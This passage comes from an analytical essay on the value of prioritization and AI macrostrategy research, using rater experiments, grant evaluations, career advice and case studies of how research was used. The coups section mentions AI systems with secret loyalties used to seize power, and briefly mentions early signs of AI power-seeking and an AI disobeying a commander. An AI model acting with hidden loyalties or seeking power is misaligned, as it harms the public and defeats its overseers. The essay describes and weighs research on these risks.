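| *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on technologies that could destroy civilization | 3 |
| *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* | 0.05 |
| *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* | 0.02 |
| A proposal to treat coal seam fires as a cause area | 0.007 |

The top three were among his five most valuable items, along with Shannon's paper and the Goodhart paper. The bottom three are also prioritization research in the wide sense, yet he valued *Superintelligence* at more than 100,000 times the coal proposal. The mean value of the six works is about 190 times that of the Goodhart paper, almost entirely because of *Superintelligence*, while the median is about 1.5 times.

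If Leech is right, the value of an extra strategy researcher depends mostly on the chance of an enormous success. A one in a thousand chance of writing another *Superintelligence* would be worth about as much as writing the Goodhart paper for certain. His ratings don't show how likely someone who joins the field now is to have such a success. They also can't be used to compare strategy research with technical AI safety, because the Goodhart paper is the only one of the 15 works close to technical safety.

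The six raters scored 0.70 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Pairs of raters ranged from 0.40 for Moorhouse and Leech to 0.91 for Leech and Yagudin. Moss was impressed, but agreement is easier when the items differ so much in value. Any rater would place the invention of information theory above a forum comment, for example. If each rater's values had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (Leech's is a little higher), two raters with an agreement score of 0.70 would still typically differ by a factor of about 35 on the same item. Even after Moss combined all six raters' estimates, the 95% interval for the value of Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times that of the Goodhart paper.

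Zhang criticized the exercise because he had little intuition for what a piece of research had changed unless he had studied it closely. Much of the value depends on particular events, such as whether a report led a funder to make a better decision. Some raters were also unsure what "value" meant, and Sempere planned to specify in future whether he wanted a work's total value or only its counterfactual value. The difference could be huge for Shannon's paper, because someone else might have developed information theory soon afterwards.

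### Nine AI safety grants

Sempere had hoped to turn the results into a standard unit of research value, but they were so inconsistent that he decided to look for better ways of collecting and combining answers. In his next experiment, six people, four of them from the first group, compared the nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. They gave ranges instead of single numbers and used two methods. One was the pairwise app. In the other, they compared each grant with a leading grant of the same type, and compared the leading grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

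When the same person rated the same grant by both methods, the two 90% ranges often did not overlap. The participants then looked at both sets of results and gave their best guesses. Many assigned most of the total value to a single grant. One participant gave 71% to research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, which is governance and strategy work, and 21% to the runner-up, a grant to two individual researchers.

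These percentages are for whole grants. If the Oxford grant cost more than 3.3 times as much as the runner-up, it did less good per dollar. The percentages also don't measure what a slightly larger grant would have achieved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which Alexander has sometimes evaluated applications, asks its evaluators for estimates closer to what a donor needs: how much good the first dollar to each organization would do and how many dollars would be useful at all.

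After an hour's discussion, the participants' ranges for the Oxford grant all overlapped, but one was so wide that it would overlap with almost any other. It ran from 0.1 to 1,000 on a scale where the nine grants were supposed to total about 100. Another ran from −16 to 54, which allows for the possibility that the grant did harm.

After the first experiment, Leech had recommended that raters discuss their ratings, because he thought large disagreements probably arise when one rater knows an important fact that another doesn't. He had also warned that discussion would fail if some participants were more persuasive or had higher status than others. In this experiment, participants may have both shared such facts and been swayed by more persuasive or higher-status participants. They had also read a briefing that contained some of Sempere's opinions of the grants. One participant thought the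 agreement came from people adjusting their totals during the discussion, not from the pairwise comparisons.

Sempere also tried to value the Oxford group directly. He assumed a 12% chance of AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the British builder. He guessed that the group's work raised the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%, mainly because its leader, Allan Dafoe, had gone on to a senior strategy post at DeepMind. He reported a reduction in existential risk of 0.081 percentage points, but his inputs multiply to 0.162. When he replaced them with ranges, he got 0.52 percentage points. A commenter found even the lowest figure too optimistic, and added that the calculation left out the group's main route to impact, building up the field.

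Despite these problems, Sempere came to prefer this kind of estimate for important decisions, because other people can see and dispute each step, which they can't do when someone only states that one grant is worth three times as much as another.

### Agreement and accuracy

A commenter who analysed the data from Alexander's survey found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too, and that the same pattern held within outreach and within technical work. The commenter took this as evidence that the answers were meaningful, but not that they were correct.

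Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each rater is typically wrong by a factor of ten, independently of the others. Taking the geometric mean of six raters' estimates cuts the typical error to a factor of about 2.6, and using 50 raters cuts it to about 1.4. If the raters also all overvalue strategy research tenfold, because they have read the same books and trust the same people, the average will be about ten times too high however many take part. Sempere chose raters whose judgement he respected, and Alexander recruited readers of his own blog, so shared errors are likely.

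A rating of a research paper is a claim about what happened because of the paper, so it can be false even if everyone agrees with it. In some other fields, researchers want to know the ratings themselves. Moss's *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* looks at comparisons in health and environmental economics, such as whether a person would rather lose an arm or a leg. Someone who would rather lose an arm is stating a preference, which isn't a mistake about the world.

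Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, points out that the best evidence that research is good is that it works, but that this evidence is unavailable for research on aligning superintelligent AI. People in the field therefore have to rely on the opinions of researchers whom other respected researchers consider good. Macrostrategy has much the same problem, since much of it concerns events that have not happened yet.

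Raters may also favour work like their own. The commenter who objected to the low value given to US policy accused Alexander's respondents of overrating the alignment community, and Zhang rated one of his own posts much higher than others did, though he was relatively harsh on another. But Alexander found no difference large enough to be interesting between respondents with policy experience and those with technical experience, which is some evidence against a strong bias of this kind in his survey.

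## Written judgements by researchers and organizations

Some researchers and organizations have explained in writing why they would or would not add another person to prioritization research. Their explanations include reasoning that scores and prices leave out. Few did a full calculation, but they stated their premises, and readers can put rough numbers on some of these to see what they imply.

### Research as an investment

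In March 2014 Katja Grace, who wrote the 2014 investigation described earlier, interviewed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about the field. In Christiano and Grace's *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research* (2014), he calls it a "very strong contender" for the best thing to be doing. (Grace discloses that he was her boyfriend.) He thought good arguments could redirect a lot of money, but his main reason was that knowledge accumulates. He would not be surprised if philanthropy in the very long term were ten or a hundred times as effective as it was then. He thought early research would help mostly by bringing that future closer, for example by teaching people which questions to ask about a cause and how to combine conflicting opinions.

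Christiano gives a longer version of this argument in Stafforini's *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*. He thought the charity he would guess was best in ten years might well do several times as much good as the one he would have picked at the time. On this view, a donor would do better to wait ten years before giving, and better still to pay for faster learning about which charities are best.

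He considered three reasons to hurry and found them fairly weak. The first was that the benefits of good deeds compound, but he thought most of them soon grow no faster than the world economy, which grows more slowly than invested money. The second was that today's problems might disappear, but he expected new ones at least as important to arise. The third, which he took most seriously, was that there might be more well-informed donors in the future, who would take the best opportunities. He doubted that their share of all giving could grow quickly for long.

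Christiano compared research with direct philanthropy in general, such as expanding successful health programmes, not with technical AI safety in particular. He also made an exception for direct work that teaches people something. Much safety research does, so his argument is weaker against it than against distributing malaria nets.

### With less time left

A simple model shows how much the argument depends on time. Suppose a group of donors spends $10 million a year, and what they learn triples the good done per dollar every ten years. This is one reading of "several times". Extra research puts them permanently one year ahead. If T years remain in which their grants can help, the gain, measured in money spent at today's effectiveness, is

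$10 million × (3^(T/10) − 1).

The gain is $260 million with 30 years left, $20 million with 10, and $3.9 million with three. If the extra research costs $5 million, it is an excellent investment in the first two cases and a poor one in the third.

Some forecasters now think the third case is too generous. The AI Futures Project (2026) announced in November that it expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. Christiano's reply about disappearing problems doesn't apply here, because if AI causes a catastrophe or settles the outcome in some other way, later donors will not have an equally good chance to affect it.

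*Broad Timelines* (March 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Ord argues that foundational research and new fields can have very high value if the wait is long. Someone who is unsure about the date can still accept this argument. In the model, a 90% chance of three years and a 10% chance of thirty give an average gain of $29.5 million, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the thirty-year case.

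But this result assumes that the one-year lead is permanent. If other researchers would have closed the gap after five years, the gain with 30 years left falls from $260 million to $7.3 million, and the average falls to about $4.2 million, which is less than the cost. The long-timelines defence of prioritization research therefore holds only for work that nobody else would have done soon.

People may also learn faster as the critical period approaches, as *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* says of AI. Its author once considered most macrostrategy intractable, but changed their mind because five to ten years is much easier to forecast than twenty, and because large language models gave some idea of what the first AGI would look like. If learning triples the value of grants over three years instead of ten, a one-year lead with three years left is worth $20 million, the same as in the original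 ten-year case.

Direct work is easier to target when a threat is closer. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls the difficulty of seeing distant threats clearly "nearsightedness". He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, because it could so easily address the wrong risk, while work on choosing a direction might be worth ten times as much early on. He assumed most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away and expected the best career advice to shift over the decades towards specialist technical work. If the critical period is now only a few years away, his reasoning favours direct safety research.

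A commenter on Ord's essay objected that people learn things from concrete research that they could never learn from abstract theorizing, and that interesting research attracts others to the field. Ord allows for some early technical work on similar grounds, since it may show whether a risk is credible.

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued more strongly for early work in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He wrote that people may do too little about scenarios in which AI comes soon, even if unlikely, because there will be no time to deal with them later. In a later interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still wanted a balanced portfolio.

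The value of extra research also depends on its purpose. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates work that makes an AI takeover less likely from work that makes the future better if no takeover happens. It concludes that people who can start work on preventing takeover immediately probably have the most influence if AI research is automated in the earlier part of a two-to-ten-year range. It also concludes that the second kind of work, which includes much of Forethought's own macrostrategy, probably matters most if automation is more than ten years away. These conclusions don't account for how likely each date is, which someone choosing a career also has to consider.

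### When the best projects are a hundred times better

*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* tentatively ranks macrostrategy above technical safety for the marginal person, mainly on the premise that the best AI interventions are a hundred times better than the median one. It calls the CHIPS Act a recent development and treats Google Brain as a separate company lab, so it was probably written between August 2022 and April 2023.

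The essay gives three other reasons to want answers to strategic questions. First, even an AI that does what its developers want could lead to a mediocre future if they give it the wrong values, and the author thinks avoiding this depends more on strategy than on technique. Second, the company that builds the first AGI will have to finish the safety work itself, so it matters which company that is and how seriously it takes the risk. Third, researchers need some idea of how their work will be used. These are good reasons, but they don't show that one more researcher would find the answers.

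The premise about effectiveness is easier to test. A hundredfold gap between the best and median projects overstates what better choices can achieve, because a few excellent projects also raise the average, which is the value someone choosing at random should expect. If the values of 100 possible projects follow a log-normal distribution and the best is 100 times as good as the median, it is only about 18 times as good as the average.

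Nobody can observe the true values in advance, so a researcher has to rate the projects and recommend the one that looks best. The table shows how much this improves on a random choice. The correlation is between ratings and true values, both on a logarithmic scale. The last column gives the number of people who must each spend a year on the recommended project instead of an average one to make a year of macrostrategy as valuable as a year of average safety work.

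| Best project compared with median | Correlation | Recommended project compared with average | People who must switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 | 18 times | 0.06 |
| 100 times | 0.5 | 6.5 times | 0.18 |
| 100 times | 0.2 | 2.3 times | 0.74 |
| 10 times | 1 | 6.5 times | 0.18 |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 2.8 times | 0.54 |
| 10 times | 0.2 | 1.6 times | 1.8 |

Even weak foresight helps if projects differ enough in value. When the gap is hundredfold, a macrostrategist whose predictions have a correlation of only 0.2 with projects' actual value needs to redirect about three people every four years. With no correlation, the recommended project is no better than average, so the macrostrategist achieves nothing, however large the gap.

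The second and fourth rows are the same because halving the correlation has the same effect as reducing the gap from hundredfold to tenfold. Evidence that projects differ enormously therefore cannot answer the question without evidence that people can tell which are better. Participants in the earlier experiment with nine AI safety grants often contradicted their own ratings, which is some reason to doubt that people can.

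The table's figures also favour macrostrategy because they are based on safety researchers choosing projects at random, when researchers already have opinions about what is useful. With a hundredfold gap, if their own judgement has a correlation of 0.4 and a macrostrategist raises it to 0.5, the recommended project is only 36% better than the one they would have chosen themselves. The macrostrategist also gives up the chance to work on a well-chosen project, so nearly three people have to switch each year to make up for it. More would have to switch if the best project has room for only a few.

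The size of the gap is also disputed. Brian Tomasik, a writer on effective altruism, argues that charities differ in effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and by much less within one field. He reasons partly that a very useful improvement to society also helps with many other problems, which narrows the differences between causes. Stafforini asked Christiano about this argument and reports his reply that it is still compatible with large differences, particularly when nobody knows whether a project's indirect effects are good or bad. Neither Tomasik nor Christiano measured the spread among AI safety projects.

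A commenter noted that the essay seemed to assume a very fast transition to a single AGI. The author at first expected it to take a year or two to go from having no "crazy systems" to AI, or whoever controls it, running the world, but later replaced this with a median of about 3.5 years and a 90% range of six months to 15 years. A slower transition leaves more time to correct a bad plan, so having the right plan at the start matters less. It also gives strategists more time to observe the systems they are planning for.

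### A good career for some people

80,000 Hours concluded in its 2026 career review that macrostrategy "could easily be a top option" for people who are a good fit. It describes these people as very good at original research, able to tell which questions matter, and comfortable working for years without finding out whether they were right. For AI macrostrategy, they also need to understand the technology well.

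According to the review, very few organizations offer jobs, and they are selective. People can work independently or in universities, but 80,000 Hours guesses that this is usually less effective because they get less feedback and have fewer ways to influence anyone. 80,000 Hours also notes that researchers have little historical precedent to learn from, and that many of the AI systems and political situations they study do not exist yet.

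Zershaaneh's *Work on macrostrategy research to help shape humanity’s future*, a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists as a drawback that it is hard to be confident about progress. 80,000 Hours replies that macrostrategy has already helped widen the range of AI risks that people work on, beyond the original focus on misalignment. It considers this "robustly valuable" because nobody knows which risks will turn out to be real.

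This reply is convincing if the first people to work on a new risk achieve more than they would by joining a larger group working on an old one. Under logarithmic returns, the tenth person to study a risk adds a hundred times as much as the thousandth, so that person could do as much good working on the new risk even if it were only a hundredth as important. But the macrostrategist gets credit only for the risks that others would have overlooked for longer.

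80,000 Hours also argues that some people should work on speculative questions now, because no one knows which risks will be most urgent or when the chance to act on them will pass. The reasons it considers for waiting are that some known risks are beginning to appear, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and early signs of power-seeking, and that later researchers will know more and may have AI to help them. The argument supports having some macrostrategists, which the field already has, but it does not show how many there should be or whether the next person to join the field should be one.

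The verdict also applies only to people who fit. Suppose one in twenty applicants would do ten times as much good in macrostrategy as in technical safety, and the others would do a tenth as much. Macrostrategy would clearly be a top option for that one applicant, but if all twenty went into it, they would on average do about 60% as much good as in technical safety, and most of that would come from one person. 80,000 Hours suggests testing fit with a small research project of 10 or 20 hours. It also says that a job in AI governance or technical safety research may be worth trying first, since the topics are more concrete and the feedback is better.

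### An organization that does not estimate its own impact

In November 2025, the director of Forethought asked for donations to hire more macrostrategists. The director called the organization a good bet but a "high variance" one, and wrote that it was "pretty unclear how to BOTEC our work", meaning how to do a back-of-the-envelope calculation of its value. In reply to a comment, Forethought confirmed that the impact of its work is hard to quantify.

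There are good reasons not to give a single figure. Most of the value may come from one or two big successes on subjects Forethought has not chosen yet, and the director was asking for largely unrestricted funding so that the research could change direction. Any single figure would depend almost entirely on the assumed chance of such a success, and donors might give it too much weight.

But Forethought does publish rough calculations on subjects at least as uncertain. In Forethought's note on timelines, two authors estimate how good the future would be, if no AI takeover happens, depending on when AI research is fully automated. Each multiplies four probabilities, including the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power and the chance that people with good enough values have influence. On a scale where 1 is a nearly ideal future, the published results are:

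| AI research automated by the end of | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Mia's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the order. Mia's and Will's estimates differ by a factor of three to five, mostly because Mia puts the chance of good enough values at 55–65% and Will puts it at 14–20%. Both still rank 2035 as the best of the three dates, but they say they might have put 2027 first with a slightly different model or on a different day.

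They nevertheless found the exercise useful. They had expected later dates to look better, but changed their minds, largely because they had underrated the chance that China would be ahead by then. An estimate of Forethought's own impact could be useful in the same way, even if nobody believed the final number.

Donors can make a similar estimate by working out how likely a donation must be to succeed for it to break even. A $1 million donation to research might, for example, move $40 million for one year to safety projects twice as good as the old ones. By the break-even rule for funders, the donation does as much good as an equal grant to the better projects if it has a 5% chance of moving the money. If nobody would otherwise have known about the better projects, a 2.5% chance is enough to match a grant to the old ones. Donors who don't know the true chance can still ask whether 5% is plausible.

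On the funding platform Manifund, Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems* lists four likely causes of failure, which cover most of the risks that an estimate of the value of such research would need to include. The research or its priorities may be wrong, nobody may act on good ideas, the organization may fail to attract and keep the best people, and it may be too slow if AGI comes extremely soon. If Forethought had an 80% chance of avoiding each cause of failure, given that it had avoided those before it, it would avoid all four about 41% of the time. If each chance were 50%, it would avoid all four about 6% of the time.

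Without an estimate, donors rely mainly on track record and endorsements. The grantmakers Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving have evaluated Forethought and recommend it to other donors. Joe Carlsmith, a former senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, considers it the best institution in the world for this kind of macrostrategy. Coefficient Giving's main funder, Good Ventures, decided Forethought did not fit its preferences, for reasons the director could not explain.

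Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who distributes money through Manifund, explained his grant by saying that he thought the track record of this kind of work was "fantastic", though he wasn't confident that it would still have a large impact. He had not engaged much with Forethought's research and relied partly on the good opinions of people he respected, including the two grantmakers, so his endorsement is not independent of theirs.

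In the same comment, he said he saw his donation as helping Forethought grow fast with more money in reserve, not as critical to its work. He had found no better use for his grant budget and leaned towards spending it, especially since Anthropic employees might soon be donating a lot. A donor with better alternatives could therefore agree with his view of the research and still decline to fund it.

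The safety researcher Ethan Perez gave more direct evidence. He wrote that Forethought's work had been among the biggest influences on his own and had raised areas that he and some collaborators had not considered or prioritized. His first-hand account is evidence that the work changed his research, but it does not show whether the new areas are better than the old ones.

Another commenter, Serhat, questioned the standard of evidence. In Forethought's paper on whether AI could drive its own rapid improvement, one estimated parameter ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, and the threshold for an intelligence explosion lies within that range. Serhat asked which independently verifiable outcomes would show that the research was working, and which findings would convince Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. An organization can answer both questions without estimating its impact, and donors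 could check the answers a few years later, which they can't do with a testimonial.

### More researchers or more advocates

Some people think the field already has more ideas than it can use. In 2025, a Washington advocate for AI regulation used public websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. The count was 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. The advocate argued that there should be more advocates than researchers, and that many researchers should change jobs.

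The argument is that research is like surveying a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more efficient, but a site with one builder and five surveyors needs another builder. In AI governance, officials who can change the law are closest to the goal, followed by advocates who persuade them, people who draft bills, and people who comment on the drafts. General research on risks and forecasts comes after all of these, at least four steps from changing what AI companies do, and most macrostrategy is at least that far away.

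The advocate had also found that politicians lacked very basic information. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, which anyone could have told them without new research.

The ratio of researchers to advocates gives a rough estimate of marginal value. If 1% more research and 1% more advocacy would each improve the chance of good policy by the same amount, then two extra researchers do as much as about half an extra advocate, so one extra advocate is worth 3.6 extra researchers. For an extra researcher to be worth as much as an extra advocate, 1% more research would have to do 3.6 times as much as 1% more advocacy, and the headcount alone isn't enough to determine whether it does.

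The count is also uncertain because the advocate decided quickly whom to include and did not publish the names. Some researchers do advocacy part-time, but allowing for this lowers the ratio only to about 2.8. The advocate also had a stake in the answer, because most of the large AI safety funders had refused to support their organization and its staff expected to lose their jobs.

One commenter agreed with the argument but still thought both practical and abstract research very important, because nobody has good enough answers yet, though they added that it makes more sense to muddle through without those answers if AI is coming soon. Christiano made a similar case for research in 2014, when Grace asked whether funders would ignore it and whether outreach would be better. According to Christiano and Grace's record, he thought many more people might care about prioritization research than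 already did, and that the main obstacle was that the "product is not good enough". However, he was talking about donors looking for the best cause, and a congressional office that has never heard of the problem may need a conversation more than a better report.

The advocate accepted that research can have enormous leverage when it is the first on a question and many people can use the result, but thought that the 200th study of AI risk, with 60 advocates to use it, has very little. By that standard, macrostrategy already has too many researchers if only Washington advocates use their work. But technical safety researchers and grantmakers can use it too, and *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* estimated that hundreds of people worked on alignment while fewer than 20 were trying to build an overall strategy. On those figures, the advocate's reasoning favours hiring another strategist, provided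 that the people working on alignment will follow the resulting strategy.

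## The record of past research being used

Defenders of prioritization research often answer doubts about whether it gets used by listing decisions it has changed. These examples show that the research can influence decisions, but each one adds to the research's value only if the decision was good and would otherwise have come later or not at all.

80,000 Hours cited four cases of research being used in its older profile of global priorities research. In 2015 GiveWell moved at least $39.7 million from individual donors to its recommended charities, and Open Philanthropy advised the foundation Good Ventures on $76.7 million of grants. The other two cases involve far more money, but the evidence for them is much weaker. They are a £2.5 billion change in British aid spending and the President's Malaria Initiative, a $1.2 billion American programme. 80,000 Hours credits the Copenhagen Consensus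 Center with helping to persuade the Bush administration to launch the initiative, citing the center's own page about its impact.

Donors were nearly certain to use GiveWell's and Open Philanthropy's research because they had asked the two organizations for advice. A macrostrategist who writes for governments or AI companies can't count on the research being used.

None of the four cases appears in the list of successes that 80,000 Hours gave for macrostrategy in 2026. In the newer list, 80,000 Hours credits researchers with spreading three ideas: that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, that comparisons between global problems should include future generations, and that the welfare of wild animals is worth working on. A footnote adds Toby Ord's advice to the United Nations. The change makes sense for a field that has turned towards AI, but 80,000 Hours chose both measures of success,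 first money and then ideas, after seeing what had gone well.

It is also hard to say who deserves credit for an idea. 80,000 Hours says that Will MacAskill and Ord were the first to emphasize future generations in such comparisons. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the Oxford institute where he worked with Ord and Nick Bostrom, Sandberg (2024) traces much of this thinking to a 2003 paper by Bostrom.

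### Britain's £2.5 billion

In 2015 Britain's Department for International Development decided to spend £2.5 billion on research into the diseases that cause the most suffering instead of on direct work. The Global Priorities Project had recommended this, and it listed the decision first among its "tangible results" when asking for donations in January 2016. The project added that it was one of several groups to make similar recommendations.

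Some readers thought even this claim was too strong. One guessed, with 75% confidence, that 5 to 50 groups had made recommendations about the balance between research and direct work. Another person, quoted in the discussion, thought the department listened mainly to bodies such as the World Bank and the Gates Foundation, and that 5% of the credit would be "incredibly high" for any small organization. A member of the project's staff said that two significant voices, the economist Angus Deaton and the Center for Global Development, had publicly recommended much the same thing, and that about half a dozen others had made narrower proposals.

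Suppose the £2.5 billion of new research did twice as much good per pound as the spending it replaced. Under the break-even rule for funders, half of the money counts, so the organization justified its annual budget of £217,000 if it had a 0.02% chance of causing the switch. A donor who knew of charities ten times as good as the new research would want a chance of about 0.2%.

Nobody can tell 0.2% from zero. Deaton and the Center for Global Development were making the same case, so the government might have done the same thing without the project. Dividing the credit equally among 20 groups would give each 5%, or £125 million, but an equal share doesn't measure what would have happened if one group had not made the case.

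The project asked the people it had advised how much its recommendation had mattered. This is the closest thing to a user survey in any of these cases, but they usually didn't want their answers shared.

It is also unclear how much spending changed. GHTC's *DFID lays out vision to tackle global challenges through investments in research* describes the Ross Fund, which the government set up to develop new technologies against infectious diseases, as a mixture of new and existing projects. To the extent that the £2.5 billion included existing projects, it overstates the change.

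The change was probably good for health. According to Business Quest, Policy Cures Research has since estimated that each dollar spent on research into neglected diseases returns $405 to society. That figure is an average for the whole field, and more than 70% of the modelled benefit falls between now and 2040. The wider aid strategy was more controversial. GEG's *Britain has a new aid strategy* summarizes an article by Nilima Gulrajani, who argued that presenting aid as a way to advance national security and prosperity might undermine the department's earlier work. Given those aims, the government may also have had its own reasons to pay for research on epidemics.

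The funding may not have continued, either. *Rethinking UK aid policy in an era of global funding cuts* (2025) lists Britain among the many donors that have since cut aid, and forecasts that global aid in 2026 will be almost a third below its 2023 level.

### Advice to the United Nations

Ord launched *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, in March 2020. According to 80,000 Hours, the office of the UN Secretary-General later invited him to advise it, and he contributed to a major UN report. The report called for AI regulation, new international institutions to govern existential risks, and a laboratory to monitor long-term issues. Sandberg says the British prime minister quoted the book in a speech to the UN General Assembly. *Dr Toby Ord*, a profile by the Oxford research group AIGI, says he has also advised the World Health Organization, the OECD and the British prime minister's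 office.

These are signs that powerful people listened, but they are weaker evidence that anybody acted differently. 80,000 Hours calls the UN proposals "in keeping with" Ord's ideas, which is a weaker claim than saying they came from him, and does not name an institution or law that resulted from the proposals. A UN report can recommend AI regulation, but national governments have to pass it, so anyone who counts the report as uptake is counting an intermediate step between research and regulation.

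Sandberg thinks the pandemic made decision-makers much more aware of global risks. Officials would therefore probably have written about such risks without Ord, though perhaps more about disease and less about AI. If Ord brought UN support for AI regulation forward by two years, he deserves credit for whatever governments did differently in those years as a result, which might be nothing.

The case supports doing research before anyone asks for it. When officials became interested, they could turn to someone who had already finished a book on the subject. An institution that started work in 2020 would have had much less to offer them.

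### The moral status of AI systems

80,000 Hours says that researchers such as Carl Shulman and Bostrom pioneered the idea that AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration. It adds that AI welfare is now on the agenda at Anthropic, and that researchers at other major AI companies are considering whether AI could be conscious.

The Future of Humanity Institute worked on the subject for a long time. Sandberg lists a 2006 paper by Bostrom on what happens to experience when a computer runs the same mind several times, and a 2021 chapter by Shulman and Bostrom on minds that might benefit from resources far more than humans do. In the institute's last years, Robert Long led its programme on digital minds. He also co-wrote a 2023 paper that assessed existing AI systems against neuroscientific theories of consciousness.

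Shulman and Bostrom treated machine consciousness as a practical question about how society should be organized if digital minds became numerous, before there were systems that would have made most people wonder whether they were conscious. Saying they "pioneered" the subject is generous, since Alan Turing was already answering objections about machine consciousness in 1950.

Some of this would surely have happened anyway. Anyone who talks to a fluent chatbot may wonder whether it feels anything, and a company with millions of users would have had to answer them. The early work may have led companies to take up the question a few years sooner, and it gave them a literature and some trained people to draw on. Nobody has published evidence of how many years it saved. 80,000 Hours reports that the research came before the companies' interest, but the order would be the same if the chatbots themselves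 had been the main cause of that interest.

Whether the change was good depends on whether present or future AI systems can suffer, which the research has not settled. If they can, a company that starts to care three years early could prevent harm on a very large scale. If they can't, the company will have wasted staff time and may have avoided useful safety tests out of concern for them. Someone could reasonably consider this the most valuable success on the list, or a mild distraction.

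### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's work on using AI to seize power is recent enough that people can check what companies did with it. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar asked AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties so that no small group has sole access. They also asked governments to oversee these companies more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

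Forethought says that its research has "already fed into AI companies' plans" and that it advises staff at leading companies, but it doesn't name any company, plan or safeguard. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote on Forethought's funding page that its work on coups seemed "somewhat influential" and that important people at Anthropic and DeepMind thought highly of the organization. Forethought's plans for 2026 included working with companies to add system integrity safeguards to their security frameworks and supporting research on how to detect secret loyalties. This suggests that at the end of 2025 companies had not yet done much of what the report recommended.

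Anthropic has since taken steps that bear on the report's concerns, but there is no public evidence that the report caused them. It revised the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. *The Enlightened Absolutists* calls this document thoughtful, but objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic also gave chosen partners early access to a model with strong offensive capabilities so that they could improve their defences. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* describes this as a possible precedent for good governance, but also as a case of a private company deciding by its own criteria who gets a strategically important capability. Davidson and colleagues wanted capabilities to be shared with partners, among other things, but they feared something close to this arrangement,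 in which one company chooses the partners.

The clearest examples of the research being used come from outside the AI companies. 80,000 Hours told Forethought that its research was one of the main influences on a new ranking of problems, which placed extreme power concentration second. The ranking could redirect many careers. However, the two organizations are closely connected, since MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and is one of Forethought's leaders. Forethought also claims some credit for a venture capital fund that invests in AI safety. In one place it says its research "helped to catalyze" the fund, and in another it makes the much stronger claim that the research "led to" it.

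Forethought has a stronger case than the Global Priorities Project that nobody else would soon have done the same work. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* describes AI-enabled coups as underexplored and Forethought's account of them as the most comprehensive so far.

It is harder to be sure that following the advice would make things better. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, notes that people want AI systems to follow instructions, obey the law, avoid concentrating power and submit to retraining, but that in many situations no system can do all of these. One of his examples is a general commanding an armoured corps with no human soldiers. An AI that would refuse to carry out the general's coup must be willing to disobey a commander, but a developer who needs to correct a faulty system may not want it to be willing to disobey.

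Company safeguards can also address only part of the problem. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and company leaders account for about 8 percentage points. If every company protected perfectly against its own leaders, about two-thirds of the risk would remain, unless the same safeguards also stopped governments.

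### Harmful, misread and forgotten work

Paul Ehrlich's warning of imminent famine is among the speculative research that governments have acted on most, which suggests that uptake alone is a poor measure of success. Besides the Indian and Chinese policies described earlier, 80,000 Hours mentions that President Nixon signed a law creating a commission on population growth, and that some Indian states made even medical care and pay raises conditional on sterilization. It uses the case to show that a vivid picture of a threat can move governments, "for better or worse".

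Ehrlich's share of the blame is as uncertain as the Global Priorities Project's share of the credit. Governments may have had other reasons to act, and other people were also warning about overpopulation. But the case shows how much a few bad outcomes could matter. If a harmful case does ten times as much damage as a typical good one does good, one harmful case for every ten good ones cancels all the benefits. Organizations that publish their successes rarely list the decisions they helped to make worse.

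Decision-makers can also act on something the researchers didn't say. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working in an Oxford programme connected with the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Sandberg describes the claim as widely cited and misunderstood. By citation count, it would rank among the institute's most influential results.

Work that nobody used is harder to find. Sandberg warns that his history of the institute is neither unbiased nor complete. His section on failures covers relations and poor communication with the university and trouble organizing a growing staff, but not research that turned out to be wrong or that people ignored. Outsiders have struggled to fill this gap. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* notes that the institute seems to have published no achievement reports in the period when Bostrom's *Superintelligence*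 came out, so it is hard to tell what else from those years the institute was proud of.

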